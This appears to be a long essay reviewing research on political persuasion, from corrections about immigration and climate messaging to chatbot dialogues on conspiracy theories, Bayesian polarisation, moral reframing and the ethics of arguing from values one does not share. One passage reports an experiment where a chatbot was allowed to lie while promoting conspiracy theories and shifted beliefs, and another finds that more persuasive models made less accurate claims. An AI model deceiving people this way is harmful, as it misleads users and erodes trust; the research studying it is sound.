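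*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments that tested this over 11 years. The researchers told some people the true figure, usually by asking whether they had heard a news story about it. In one experiment, people's estimates fell by six points when they only read the figure and by 11 when the researchers explicitly corrected their guess. Their attitudes to immigration did not consistently change.

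The individual results show why it helps to repeat an experiment. In a 2016 working paper, Hopkins and colleagues asked people to rate on a five-point scale how far they wanted to reduce legal immigration. In 2006, people who guessed the number and were then corrected scored 3.74, compared with 3.51 for people who only guessed. The correction seemed to have made them more restrictive, and this survey alone might have been reported as another backfire effect. In 2008, people who read the true figure scored 3.53, compared with 3.83 for those who guessed, so the information seemed to have made them less restrictive. Both differences were statistically significant. Perhaps people resent being corrected but don't mind being informed, so the researchers tested this in two more surveys in 2010. In one, plain information made people more restrictive, unlike in 2008, and in the other it had almost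 no effect.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the mistaken number may result from people's attitudes. When a pollster asks how many immigrants there are, someone who dislikes immigration for other reasons gives a large number because it fits that dislike. Correcting the number then doesn't change those reasons. The number is also a strange thing to base an attitude on. If Ben thinks that immigrants lower wages, learning that there are fewer of them than he assumed doesn't show that he is wrong about wages.

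Sometimes people accept a fact but change the standard they judge it by. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) gave Americans accurate information about how much Mexican immigrants rely on welfare. Attitudes to immigration changed little, and people seemed instead to have revised their view of what was acceptable in an immigrant. Rovelo and colleagues call this moving the goalposts and describe their evidence as suggestive. The shift may also have a more innocent explanation, since few people have settled on an acceptable rate of welfare use. When a researcher asks for one, they may work it out from the figure they have just read.

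The largest body of evidence concerns climate change. *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) combined 76 experiments with a total of 76,033 participants. It measured effects by *Hedges' g*, the difference, in standard deviations, between people who saw a message and people who did not. In the 69 experiments with messages meant to strengthen belief in climate change or concern about it, the average effect was g = 0.08, though it varied with the question. At g = 0.08, the average person who saw a message scored higher than about 53% of those who hadn't, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

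| What the researchers measured | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.12 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.10 |
| Sense of the risk | 0.11 |
| Concern or worry | 0.08 |
| Support for climate policies | 0.01 |

The messages changed beliefs slightly and barely changed support for policies. Liberals, moderates and conservatives responded about equally.

Rode and colleagues offer several explanations. Policies cost money, many of the messages did not mention any policy, and people also have to see how a policy would solve the problem, which requires another belief about consequences. Someone can become convinced that the climate is warming and still think that a carbon tax in one country would do nothing about it. Beliefs also moved so little that we shouldn't expect much change in support for policies. If a third of a 0.12 change in belief carried over,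 support would change by 0.04, which would be hard to distinguish from zero.

Messages meant to make people doubt climate change had a larger effect, g = −0.29. Rode and colleagues conclude that belief in climate change is easier to weaken than to strengthen. But the evidence comes from only 14 experiments, and most Americans already believed the climate was changing, so their belief had more room to fall than to rise.

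### When attitudes follow

In other experiments, attitudes changed along with beliefs. Sides mentions a study in which a broader set of facts about immigrants, including how well they do economically and how many learn English, increased support for immigration. An earlier version of the welfare paper, *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes* (2024), calls a study by Haaland and Roth a notable exception to the usual result. They gave Americans research evidence that immigration had not harmed the labour market, and support for immigration rose.

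*Immigration is difficult* informed people about the process of immigrating legally. Most Americans across the political spectrum know little about it, and learning how hard it is made people more favourable to immigration. The paper suggests that this approach is more promising than challenging sceptics about the effects or numbers of immigrants. It may work because people who say that immigrants should "get in line" assume there is a line to join, and may never have had reason to defend that assumption.

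These facts seem more relevant to people's reasons for their views on immigration than the size of the immigrant population. Workers who fear for their wages have reason to care whether immigration lowers pay, and someone who cares about fairness has reason to care whether the rules give people a reasonable chance. This would explain the pattern, although the studies also differ in other ways and nobody chose them to test that explanation. The explanation also fits the Gallup polls on the death penalty, since evidence about deterrence would be worth offering to the supporters who said it would change their minds.

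### Conversations with chatbots

Most of these experiments gave everyone the same message, which can easily fail to address what a particular person believes. A conversation is a better way to find out what that person believes, but until recently conversations were too expensive to test on thousands of people.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20%, and the effect persisted two months later. Someone who had started at 80 on the 100-point scale would typically have ended at about 64, less sure but still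 inclined to believe. Participants also became more doubtful about conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

The finding looks safe, although the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper in 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added extra rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 include 2,044 believers in the main analyses and still show a fall of about 20%. Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots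 help debunk conspiracy theories*).

Several further studies have tested whether the facts changed people's minds, or something else did, such as being impressed by an AI. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations worked even when participants thought the AI was a human being. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation among 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* describes another study, in which people who felt persuaded overwhelmingly gave the chatbot's rational, evidence-based approach as the reason. People are not always right about what persuaded them, but their answers agree with the other results.

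The form of the evidence also seems to matter. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment from the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump, when some Democrats thought the attack was faked and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Five turns of conversation reduced these beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with control groups, one of which had read a fact sheet about the shooting.

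Adapting the argument to a person's values made no detectable difference in the one study here that tried it. Shaye-Ann Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in the 2020 election. One version of the chatbot tailored its information to each person's claim, and another also tailored it to their values. Both reduced belief in fraud more than a simple statement that the claim was false, with no significant difference between them. This may be because the question was factual, and whether someone cares most about loyalty or fairness has no bearing on how many ballots were forged.

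Conversations can change attitudes too. The Anti-Defamation League's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes a study, supported by the organisation, in which talking to a chatbot made people less likely to believe these theories and more favourable towards Jews. The belief and the attitude are unusually close in this case, because believing that Jews secretly control the banks gives a person a reason to dislike them, and the person loses that reason on learning that the story is false.

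The method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss with a chatbot a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for the theory in some conversations and against it in others, and allowed it to lie. It changed average belief substantially in both directions. People who heard arguments for the theory rated the chatbot as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

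Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more of the very large changes in belief than arguing for one, and a later correction could undo the effect of the arguments in favor. When the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate information, it became much less persuasive when it promoted conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. A speaker can still mislead people by selecting true facts, but the instruction to be accurate removed most of the problem in this case.

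Together with the earlier experiments, this suggests that people respond to what looks like good evidence and often can't tell whether it is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found something similar on a much larger scale, testing 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Additional training raised a model's persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%, while tailoring messages to the individual had less effect. The gains came largely from filling the conversation with information. But a check of 466,769 of the models' claims showed that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

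### When the same evidence drives people apart

On 27 September 2018, Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified before the United States Senate about her accusation that he had assaulted her. Beforehand, 42% of Americans told pollsters they didn't know whom to believe. A few days later, only 22% were undecided, while 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh.

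Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) use this case in *Change My View* to argue that people can reason correctly from the same evidence and end up disagreeing more. They assume that people follow Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. To apply it, a person estimates how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true and if it were false. Those estimates often depend on background beliefs, such as whether a witness is honest, and people can differ about those beliefs.

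For example, suppose that two other residents of Ben's city, Carla and Dev, both think there is a 50% chance that low earners will gain from the congestion charge. The council then publishes a study saying that they will. Carla is 90% sure that the council is honest, and Dev thinks there is only a 10% chance of it. They agree on how each kind of council would behave:

| | Chance of such a study if low earners will gain | Chance of such a study if they will lose |
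|---|---|---|
| Honest council | 90% | 10% |
| Dishonest council | 30% | 60% |

A dishonest council is more likely to publish the study when low earners will lose, because it then has something to hide. For Carla, the chance of seeing the study is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84 if low earners will gain and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15 if they will lose. She therefore raises her probability that they will gain to 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.15), or about 85%. For Dev, the two figures are 0.36 and 0.55, so his probability falls to 40%. Their probabilities are now 45 points apart, even though they began in agreement about low earners, read the same study and made no mistakes.

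They care equally about low earners, and their values played no part in the calculation. Some of what looks like cultural cognition may be only this kind of calculation. If Dev became more hostile to the charge after reading a favourable study, Ana would do better to ask what he thinks of the council than to assume he was arguing in bad faith.

Freeborn and colleagues cite work by Jern, Chang and Kemp, who called this kind of polarisation "not only possible but relatively common". Their own formal argument uses a simpler model, in which the evidence (E) bears on a background belief (M), and the background belief bears on the claim in dispute (P). As printed, it has the two people agreeing on Pr(M | E), the probability of the background belief once they have seen the evidence. That can't be right, because the evidence would then bring them into full agreement. The argument works if they agree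 instead on the *likelihoods*, which are the probability of the evidence if the background belief is true, Pr(E | M), and if it is false, Pr(E | ¬M). Someone who starts with probability *p* in the background belief should then end with

Pr(M | E) = Pr(E | M) × *p* / [Pr(E | M) × *p* + Pr(E | ¬M) × (1 − *p*)]

and the final gap between two people on the disputed claim is

gap on P = [Pr(P | M) − Pr(P | ¬M)] × gap on M after the evidence.

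Suppose the council has forecast that low earners will gain. The background belief is that the council's forecasts are reliable. Carla thinks this is 80% likely, and Dev thinks it is 20% likely. The evidence is that last year's forecast about a new bus lane came true. Both think that forecast had an 80% chance of coming true if the council's forecasts are reliable and a 20% chance if they aren't. They also agree that low earners have a 90% chance of gaining if the forecasts are reliable and a 30% chance if they aren't.

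Dev's trust in the forecasts rises from 20% to (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 50%, so he now gives low earners a 60% chance of gaining. Carla's trust rises from 80% to 94%, so she gives them a chance of about 86.5%. Their final estimates are 26.5 points apart. The table shows what would have happened if one of them had started at 50% instead.

| Trust in the forecasts before the evidence | Carla's final probability that low earners gain | Dev's final probability | Final gap |
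|---|---|---|---|
| Carla 80%, Dev 20% | 86.5% | 60% | 26.5 points |
| Carla 80%, Dev 50% | 86.5% | 78% | 8.5 points |
| Carla 50%, Dev 20% | 78% | 60% | 18 points |

Moving one person's background belief towards the other's always shrinks their final disagreement. Freeborn and colleagues say it shrinks in proportion, but both changes in the table halve the initial gap in trust, and one cuts the final gap by 68% while the other cuts it by only 32%. If both people's background beliefs change, the final gap can grow even when those beliefs end up closer together. With trust of 99% and 50%, Carla and Dev would end up 20 points apart on whether the forecasts are reliable. With trust of 50% and 10%, they would end up 49 points apart.

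The simpler model also can't explain the Kavanaugh hearing, because in this model evidence always moves everyone in the same direction. Carla and Dev, for example, both became more confident that low earners would gain. Evidence can move people in opposite directions only if it means different things to them, as the council's study did.

Freeborn and colleagues conclude from the model that a persuader should concede a point before offering evidence. They argue that a concession brings the two sides' background beliefs closer together. But whether this helps to persuade the other side depends on whose beliefs change. In the last row of the table, Carla has conceded that the council may be less reliable than she thought, and Dev still ends up at 60%, as he did without her concession. The gap shrank because Carla changed her mind. To change Dev's, she needs to raise his trust. Her concession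 might do that indirectly, by convincing him that she is fair-minded and worth listening to, which is how Freeborn and colleagues suggest empathy works.

They looked for evidence on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Posters who change their minds award a symbol called a delta to the reply that persuaded them. In one exchange, the poster argued that a well-paid job one dislikes is better than a badly paid job one enjoys. One person, who failed to persuade the poster, began by explaining what was wrong with the poster's thinking. Another, who succeeded, agreed that more money would make most people happier up to a point, and then argued that beyond a comfortable income, enjoying the work matters more.

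The data cover 3,051 posts and 293,297 comments. Freeborn and colleagues had a language model label the tactics in each reply, then estimated how each tactic related to the chance of a delta. A positive coefficient means the tactic was associated with more changes of mind.

| Tactic | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding or compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Establishing credibility | +0.07 (not significant) |
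| Logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions | −0.37 |
| Deflecting | −0.48 |

These are correlations, and Freeborn and colleagues say that they have not yet controlled for the topic, the length of the reply or its place in the thread. A poster who is already wavering is easier to agree with, so some concessions may result from the poster's change of mind. People who post there have also asked others to argue with them, which few voters do.

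The labels are another weakness. The researchers checked 200 replies by hand and thought the labels for concession and challenge looked sound, but those for empathy less so. They argue that labeling errors should make the associations look weaker than they are. This is true of random errors, but a language model might tend to label any friendly exchange as containing a concession, and friendly exchanges may be more likely to end in a delta anyway, which would make the association look stronger than it is.

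The negative coefficient for logical reasoning is the hardest to take at face value. In the chatbot experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to hear evidence against their belief, and hearing it changed people's minds. Reddit commenters choose their own tactics, and they may use more evidence when a poster is being stubborn. The label also covers any reply that mentions evidence, even if it uses the evidence badly. In the successful reply about the two jobs, the writer conceded that money matters, but also gave a reason why it matters less to someone who already has enough and described turning down a better-paid job.

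## Arguing from values the other person already holds

The Reddit commenter who changed the poster's mind about the two jobs assumed that the poster already wanted to be happy, and argued that, beyond a comfortable income, an enjoyable job would make the poster happier than extra pay would. In an argument of this kind, the speaker finds a value the listener already holds and tries to show that the disputed position serves it.

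Ana can try this with Ben. Suppose he gives his children's health a weight of 3 but has never connected it with traffic, so he assumes the congestion charge would not affect it. Ana tells him that exhaust fumes harm growing lungs and that the charge would take cars off the road his children walk along to school. If he is fully convinced, the believed effect goes from 0 to +1 and his support rises from −8 to −5 without any change in his weights, just as it would if he learned that emptier roads would get him home sooner.

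The new belief will also change some of his other views. He opposed the ban on wood-burning stoves at −3, but if he believes cleaner air protects his children's lungs, the ban also gains 3 points and he becomes indifferent to it. His view of free swimming lessons should not change, because they would help children without cleaning the air. If he comes to like the lessons more as well, Ana may have made him care more about his children's health, in addition to changing his belief about clean air.

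Ana can gain at most 3 points by appealing to children's health. Freedom to drive is Ben's main reason for opposing the charge, but by appealing to that same value she could gain 5 points if she persuaded him that emptier roads would make up for the fee, and 10 if he decided that drivers would be much freer on balance.

That will be harder because Ben has already made up his mind about driving, but a similar approach has worked elsewhere. *Moral reframing accuracy is enhanced through an educational intervention* (Selterman, Welker and Duong, 2025) describes an experiment by Thomas and colleagues on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Conservatives, who have historically opposed cash welfare, supported basic income more when the researchers presented it as financial freedom, which lets people decide for themselves what is best.

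*The Importance of Public Meaning for Political Persuasion* (2018) offers a similar explanation of the rapid rise in American support for same-sex marriage. On this account, activists kept repeating arguments that gave people new criteria for judging the question, and so changed what seemed to be at stake. Most of those who became supporters probably didn't change their underlying attitudes to gay relationships. If that is right, public opinion on a law can change while most people go on caring about the same things.

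### Arguments and vocabulary

Psychologists use the term *moral reframing* for arguing for a position from the audience's moral values instead of the speaker's own. In practice, they also apply it to messages that contain hardly any argument. Ana could print a leaflet with a photograph of a child and the words "Family comes first. Back the charge." Ben would recognise his own values in it, but it gives him no reason to think the charge would help his family. He might still warm to the charge, much as the South African borrowers responded to the photograph on the lender's letter.

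When the speaker does make an argument, the listener can dispute it. The philosopher John Rawls (1997) gives a historical example in *Public Reason Revisited*. In 1784 and 1785, Patrick Henry wanted Virginia to establish the Anglican Church. He argued that Christian knowledge improved people's morals and restrained their vices, which other Virginians wanted too. He seems not to have argued that it was good in itself, which would have meant little to anyone outside the faith. Because Henry's argument was about consequences, James Madison could answer it with evidence. He replied that an orderly society didn't need an established church, and cited Pennsylvania, which had prospered without one.

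Most experiments on moral reframing pair an argument with matching vocabulary, so it is hard to tell which of the two persuades people.

### Feinberg and Willer's experiments

The best-known experiments are by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who ran six online studies with 1,322 participants, according to Stanford News (2015). They started from *moral foundations theory*, which traces moral judgments to concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In surveys, American liberals tend to give more weight than conservatives to care and fairness, while conservatives tend to give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity.

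Feinberg and Willer first studied how people write to persuade their opponents. They asked 93 liberals for a few sentences that would convince conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and 84 conservatives for a few sentences that would convince liberals to make English the official language of the United States. Few writers appealed to their audience's values, even though persuading later readers would enter them in a draw for $50.

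| What the writers did | Liberals on same-sex marriage | Conservatives on official English |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed to their own side's values | 74% | 70% |
| Appealed to the audience's values | 9% | 8% |
| Attacked the audience's values | 34% | 14% |

One liberal, for instance, told religious readers that their religion should play no part in the country's laws.

People are better at recognising a reframed argument than at thinking of one. When Feinberg and Willer showed other participants two ready-made arguments, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives picked the reframed one as more likely to persuade the other side.

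The remaining four studies tested whether reframed arguments work. Participants read a short article and rated their support for a policy on a five-point scale. The table shows how much higher the target group's support was after the reframed article than after the comparison article.

| Position | Reframed argument | Comparison | Target group | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
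| Obama's health care law | Purity: uninsured people mean more infected, unclean Americans | Fairness argument | Conservatives | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) |
| High military spending | Fairness: the military helps poor people get ahead | Loyalty and authority argument | Liberals | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) |
| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty: same-sex couples are proud, patriotic Americans | Fairness argument | Conservatives | 0.58 (0.18 to 0.98) |
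| Same-sex marriage | The same loyalty argument | Article about skiing | Conservatives | 0.52 (0.02 to 1.02) |
| Official English | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination | Article about neckties | Liberals | 0.42 (0.07 to 0.77) |

Half a point on a five-point scale is a lot for one short article, but three of the five intervals start just above zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. The comparisons with skiing and neckties are the most informative, because in the health care and military studies we can't tell whether the reframed article persuaded people or the usual one put them off.

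The results for "conservatives" describe people slightly right of centre and may not hold for committed conservatives. Most participants leaned left, and Feinberg and Willer estimated the effect on conservatives at one standard deviation to the right of their sample's average. This is between 4.7 and 4.9 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative. The estimates for liberals, at about 2 on the same scale, do describe liberals.

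The article in the military study seems to have worked as an argument. Liberals who read the fairness article agreed more, by 0.63 points, that the military reduces inequality, and this statistically accounted for part of their greater support for military spending. We would expect this if the article had changed what they believed about the military's effects. But readers who came to like the military for some other reason might also have agreed with a flattering statement about it.

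The loyalty article looks less like an argument. It describes same-sex couples as patriotic, but their patriotism doesn't show that letting them marry would serve the nation. The article may have worked by making the couples seem like part of the reader's own group. Feinberg and Willer also chose words for each article from a dictionary of moral terms, such as "unclean" and "disgusting" for purity. To separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the wording, someone would have to test the same argument in plain words and the same words without the argument.

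### Candidates and canvassers

Voelkel and Feinberg (2018), in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, tested reframed arguments against the 2016 presidential candidates. Ten weeks before the election, 397 Americans read one of two messages attacking Donald Trump. One accused him of discriminating against Muslims, and the other of disloyalty to his country, including dodging the draft during the Vietnam War. Conservatives who read about discrimination rated their likelihood of voting for him at 75 out of 100 on average, while those who read about disloyalty rated it at 56. In a second study, with 392 people, liberals supported Hillary Clinton less after reading that she had taken millions of dollars from Wall Street banks for speeches than after reading that she had failed American soldiers in Benghazi.

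The effect on Trump's supporters is striking, but it comes from only 85 conservatives, and the margin of error puts it anywhere from 6 to 32 points. There was also no neutral message for comparison, so part of the difference may have arisen because the charge of discrimination made some conservatives more determined to vote for him. The two messages also contained different facts, and learning about the draft for the first time might have been enough to lower a conservative's opinion of Trump.

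Selterman and colleagues describe a later experiment in which conservatives read messages from candidates with progressive economic policies. The conservatives supported these candidates more when the candidates talked about authority, loyalty and purity than when they talked about equality and justice. This looks more like an effect of the candidates' vocabulary, or of their seeming to be on the readers' side, than of an argument that higher taxes serve loyalty.

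All these researchers guessed people's values from their politics. In a field experiment by Kalla, Levine and Broockman, reported in *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, canvassers instead listened for the moral values each voter expressed. Fifty-two canvassers for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England talked to 1,034 voters about abortion and adapted their appeals to each voter's values. For example, they could tell a voter who talked about fairness that it was only fair to support women in their decisions.

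The conversations greatly increased people's interest in taking action. Kalla and colleagues report only "some evidence" that views on abortion policy changed, although an earlier study of long canvassing conversations had found no effect on abortion attitudes. Besides reframing the issue, the canvassers listened without judgment and worked the voter's values into a personal story, as WABE's *A new way to talk about abortion?* explains. Deep canvassing of this kind can change minds without any reframing. The improvement over the earlier study may be due to the moral appeal, but comparing two separate experiments can't establish that.

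### Failures and wrong guesses

*Willingness to use moral reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) lists five papers in which reframing failed or produced mixed results, and Selterman and colleagues mention another. In one of the five, by Day and colleagues, the messages worked only when they appealed to conservative values. The chatbot that tailored its evidence on election fraud to people's values also did no better than the one that tailored it only to their claims.

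Feinberg and Willer have suggested that some of the failures were due to the messages. They think reframing works when a message stirs the right moral emotions and sounds right to its audience. This is plausible, since the messages in Day's experiments were only a sentence long. But if we judge whether a message sounded right by whether it persuaded anyone, no failure could count against the technique, so researchers would have to rate the messages before testing them.

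Wrong guesses about the audience's values may explain more. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 people and asked participants which moral value mattered most to them. Most liberals and most conservatives chose care and compassion. Messages that appealed to a person's top value modestly increased concern about climate change and support for climate policies across the political spectrum. Messages that appealed to the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

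This fits the large overlaps that Hanel and his colleagues found between other social groups. It also suggests that the usual advice, to appeal to purity with conservatives and fairness with liberals, is risky. A conservative may give purity more weight than most liberals do and still care more about compassion than about purity or fairness. Ana would do better to ask Ben what matters to him than to infer it from how he votes.

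The same problem affects attempts to teach reframing. Selterman and colleagues found that students who took an online course called Perspectives became better at recognising reframed arguments than students still waiting to take it, though two of the three researchers work for the institute that created the course. Recognising such arguments is also easier than writing them, and a student who has learned which values go with which party may have learned to make the mistake that Reinero and colleagues describe.

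### How much matching helps on average

Moral reframing is one kind of *message matching*, which means adapting a message to its recipient. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experiments, with 206,482 participants, on messages that matched people's goals, needs or values. The experiments covered volunteering, health and shopping as well as politics. One typical finding is that people who volunteer for altruistic reasons respond better to messages about the benefits to society, while people who want to meet others respond better to messages about networking.

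Matched messages were more persuasive, with an average correlation of *r* = 0.20, where 0 would mean that matching made no difference. At 0.20, the average person who saw a matched message was more persuaded than about 66% of the comparison group. Other forms of matching, such as adapting a message to someone's age, usually average less than 0.10.

Ana should expect a smaller effect. The effect was largest when researchers compared the matched message with one that conflicted with people's motives, so part of it reflects how badly the conflicting message did. It was also larger when researchers created the motive, for example by giving participants a goal, than when they measured motives people already had, and Ana has to work with the values Ben already holds. Results varied a great deal, with some studies finding no benefit and some finding harm.

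O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reached a more discouraging conclusion from 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. The better option typically had an advantage of about r = 0.10. They also calculated *prediction intervals*, the range of results to expect the next time someone makes the same choice. These usually included negative values, meaning that the option that was better on average could be the less persuasive one next time. This was true even when they accounted for the circumstances in which an option was supposed to work best.

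Suppose, for example, that one option has an average advantage of 0.10 over another, but that this advantage varies across campaigns with a standard deviation of 0.15. In 95% of campaigns the advantage will fall between about −0.19 and +0.39, and in about one campaign in four the option that is better on average will do worse. With enough studies, researchers could be very sure of the average and still not know which option would work better in a particular campaign.

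Messages may still persuade people. O'Keefe and Hoeken compared messages with each other, not with no message, and two very persuasive messages can differ very little in their effect. For Ana, having a good reason to offer Ben probably matters more than how she frames it.

Reviews of moral appeals in particular are no more encouraging. *Framing Morality* covers 57 experiments and finds that moral appeals work best when they fit the audience's values. But in some studies, appeals that didn't mention morality were at least as persuasive, especially when the issue had little moral relevance. Moral appeals also sometimes backfired with people who knew little about the subject or were already hostile. There is less evidence on whether moral appeals change behaviour. One study found that conservatives recycled more after reading appeals to loyalty, authority and purity, and that the effect lasted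 14 weeks. But *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis, begins by noting that the evidence on behaviour is mixed and that little is known about when such appeals work.

### Convictions that harden

A moral appeal can persuade people but also make them less willing to compromise. In *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, Kodapanakkal and colleagues report three experiments, with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults, on crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Participants read a moral objection to the technology, a nonmoral objection or neither. Both kinds of objection turned people against the technologies, but people who read the moral one also came to see the issue in more moral terms and were less willing to compromise on it, in both words and actions. The nonmoral objection led people to see the issue in less moral terms than before.

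Further analysis suggested that anger and disgust drove the first change, while the thought that the technologies were expensive drove the second. Kodapanakkal and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so its results are tentative and need testing in later research. Many people also probably had no firm opinion on these issues, whereas attitudes to abortion or immigration might already be too moralised to become much more so.

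The result still gives Ana a reason to think about what she wants. If she needs a majority for the charge next month, her new allies' stubbornness may not matter. If she hopes the two sides will settle on a lower fee or an exemption for night workers, she might prefer to tell Ben how much time he would save. Nonmoral appeals often persuade as well as moral ones, so she may lose little persuasive power by doing this.

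Feinberg and Willer also worry that appealing to a value may strengthen it. A liberal who argues for public health care by describing uninsured people as unclean may win some support for the policy, but she may also encourage readers to judge other policies by how disgusting the people they help seem. She would then have changed how readers weigh their values, in a direction she would hate, and insulted the uninsured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes in its list of commonly manipulative tactics inducing an emotion that makes an option seem more appropriate than it is, and disgust at sick people could well be such an emotion.

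### Using reasons one does not share

Some people dislike reframing even when they think it will work. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals with some concern for the environment to imagine running a workshop for local people who were more conservative and less concerned. Given a choice between a message in conservative terms and one in liberal terms, 73% chose the conservative one. They tended to choose it because they thought it would be more persuasive, while those who chose the liberal one wanted to be true to their own beliefs and values. On average, both groups felt that the liberal message was more consistent with their integrity. Many of the 73% were apparently willing to accept some discomfort for the sake of the environment, though they only had to imagine delivering the message.

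Whether they had reason to feel uncomfortable depends on what they believed. If Ana cares about children's health too, but less than she cares about clean air, she can tell Ben about the fumes with a clear conscience, because she believes the reason she gives even though she leaves out her main one. *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), by Micah Schwartzman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that judges must believe the reasons in their own opinions, but that this sincerity demands less than candor and is enough to make a judgment legitimate. By that standard Ana is sincere with Ben, even if she isn't fully candid. She would be lying if she thought the charge would do nothing for his children.

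The case is harder to judge when the speaker rejects the value altogether. Suppose Ana is an atheist, and her neighbour Ruth believes that God entrusted human beings with looking after the earth. Ana thinks anyone who believes this has good reason to support the charge. Should she tell Ruth so?

Rawls thought that such arguments were legitimate under certain conditions. He asked how citizens with different *comprehensive doctrines* (whole religious or philosophical outlooks) can share a democracy. On fundamental political questions, he wanted them to justify their positions with reasons that others could reasonably accept. He also described two kinds of discourse that are not part of this public reasoning but can support it. In a *declaration*, people explain how their own doctrine leads them to endorse a reasonable conception of justice, without expecting others to share the doctrine. In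 *reasoning from conjecture*, they argue from what they take to be another person's doctrine, and try to show her that she can endorse such a conception too. For example, an atheist might suggest to a believer who distrusts democracy that a democratic constitution marks the limits God sets to human liberty.

Rawls insisted that conjecture be "sincere and not manipulative". The speaker has to explain what she is trying to do and admit that she doesn't assert the premises herself. Her aim is to clear up a misunderstanding, which may be partly her own. So Ana would have to tell Ruth that she doesn't believe in God, explain why she thinks Ruth's faith supports the charge, and be ready to hear that she has misunderstood that faith. Rawls was writing about people's allegiance to democracy, but his conditions make just as much sense for a conversation between neighbours about traffic.

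Schwartzman developed the idea in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012) as a way to reason with some citizens who reject public reason. He defended it against the objections that it is insincere, that it is a form of cultural imperialism, and that the speaker lacks the authority to interpret someone else's beliefs.

Rawls's conditions largely answer the objection that Ana is being insincere. She claims only that if God entrusted the earth to people, Ruth has a reason to support the traffic charge, and Ana believes that. According to a profile in the Virginia Journal, Schwartzman objects to insincere officials because they disrespect the people they govern and corrupt public deliberation. Ana does neither, since Ruth knows what Ana believes and can judge the argument for herself. This defence would fail if Ana privately thought that Ruth's faith had nothing to do with traffic.

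The charge of cultural imperialism is stronger when the speaker belongs to a powerful group. If officials keep telling a religious minority what its scriptures mean, and their reading always suits the government, the minority has reason to resent it even if every official is sincere. Ana doesn't have that kind of power over Ruth. She is also asking less of Ruth than if she told her to leave religion out of the discussion. Still, conjecture can go wrong if the speaker never lets herself be corrected, which is one reason to take seriously Rawls's remark that she may be the one who has misunderstood.

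Ana doesn't need authority to point out what seems to follow from Ruth's belief, because Ruth is in a better position to check. But as an outsider, Ana may misjudge how Ruth's church understands stewardship, or how much it matters to Ruth compared with the rest of her faith. Such mistakes could backfire. In experiments by Reinero and colleagues, people who heard an appeal to the wrong value sometimes moved further from the position being argued for.

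The political theorist Keith Dowding sets a stricter condition, that persuaders use only reasons they themselves accept. On this view, Ana's openness isn't enough. The condition has some appeal because the argument could change Ruth's mind about the charge but not Ana's. If Ruth showed that stewardship gave Ruth no reason to support the charge, Ana would keep her own view and look for another argument.

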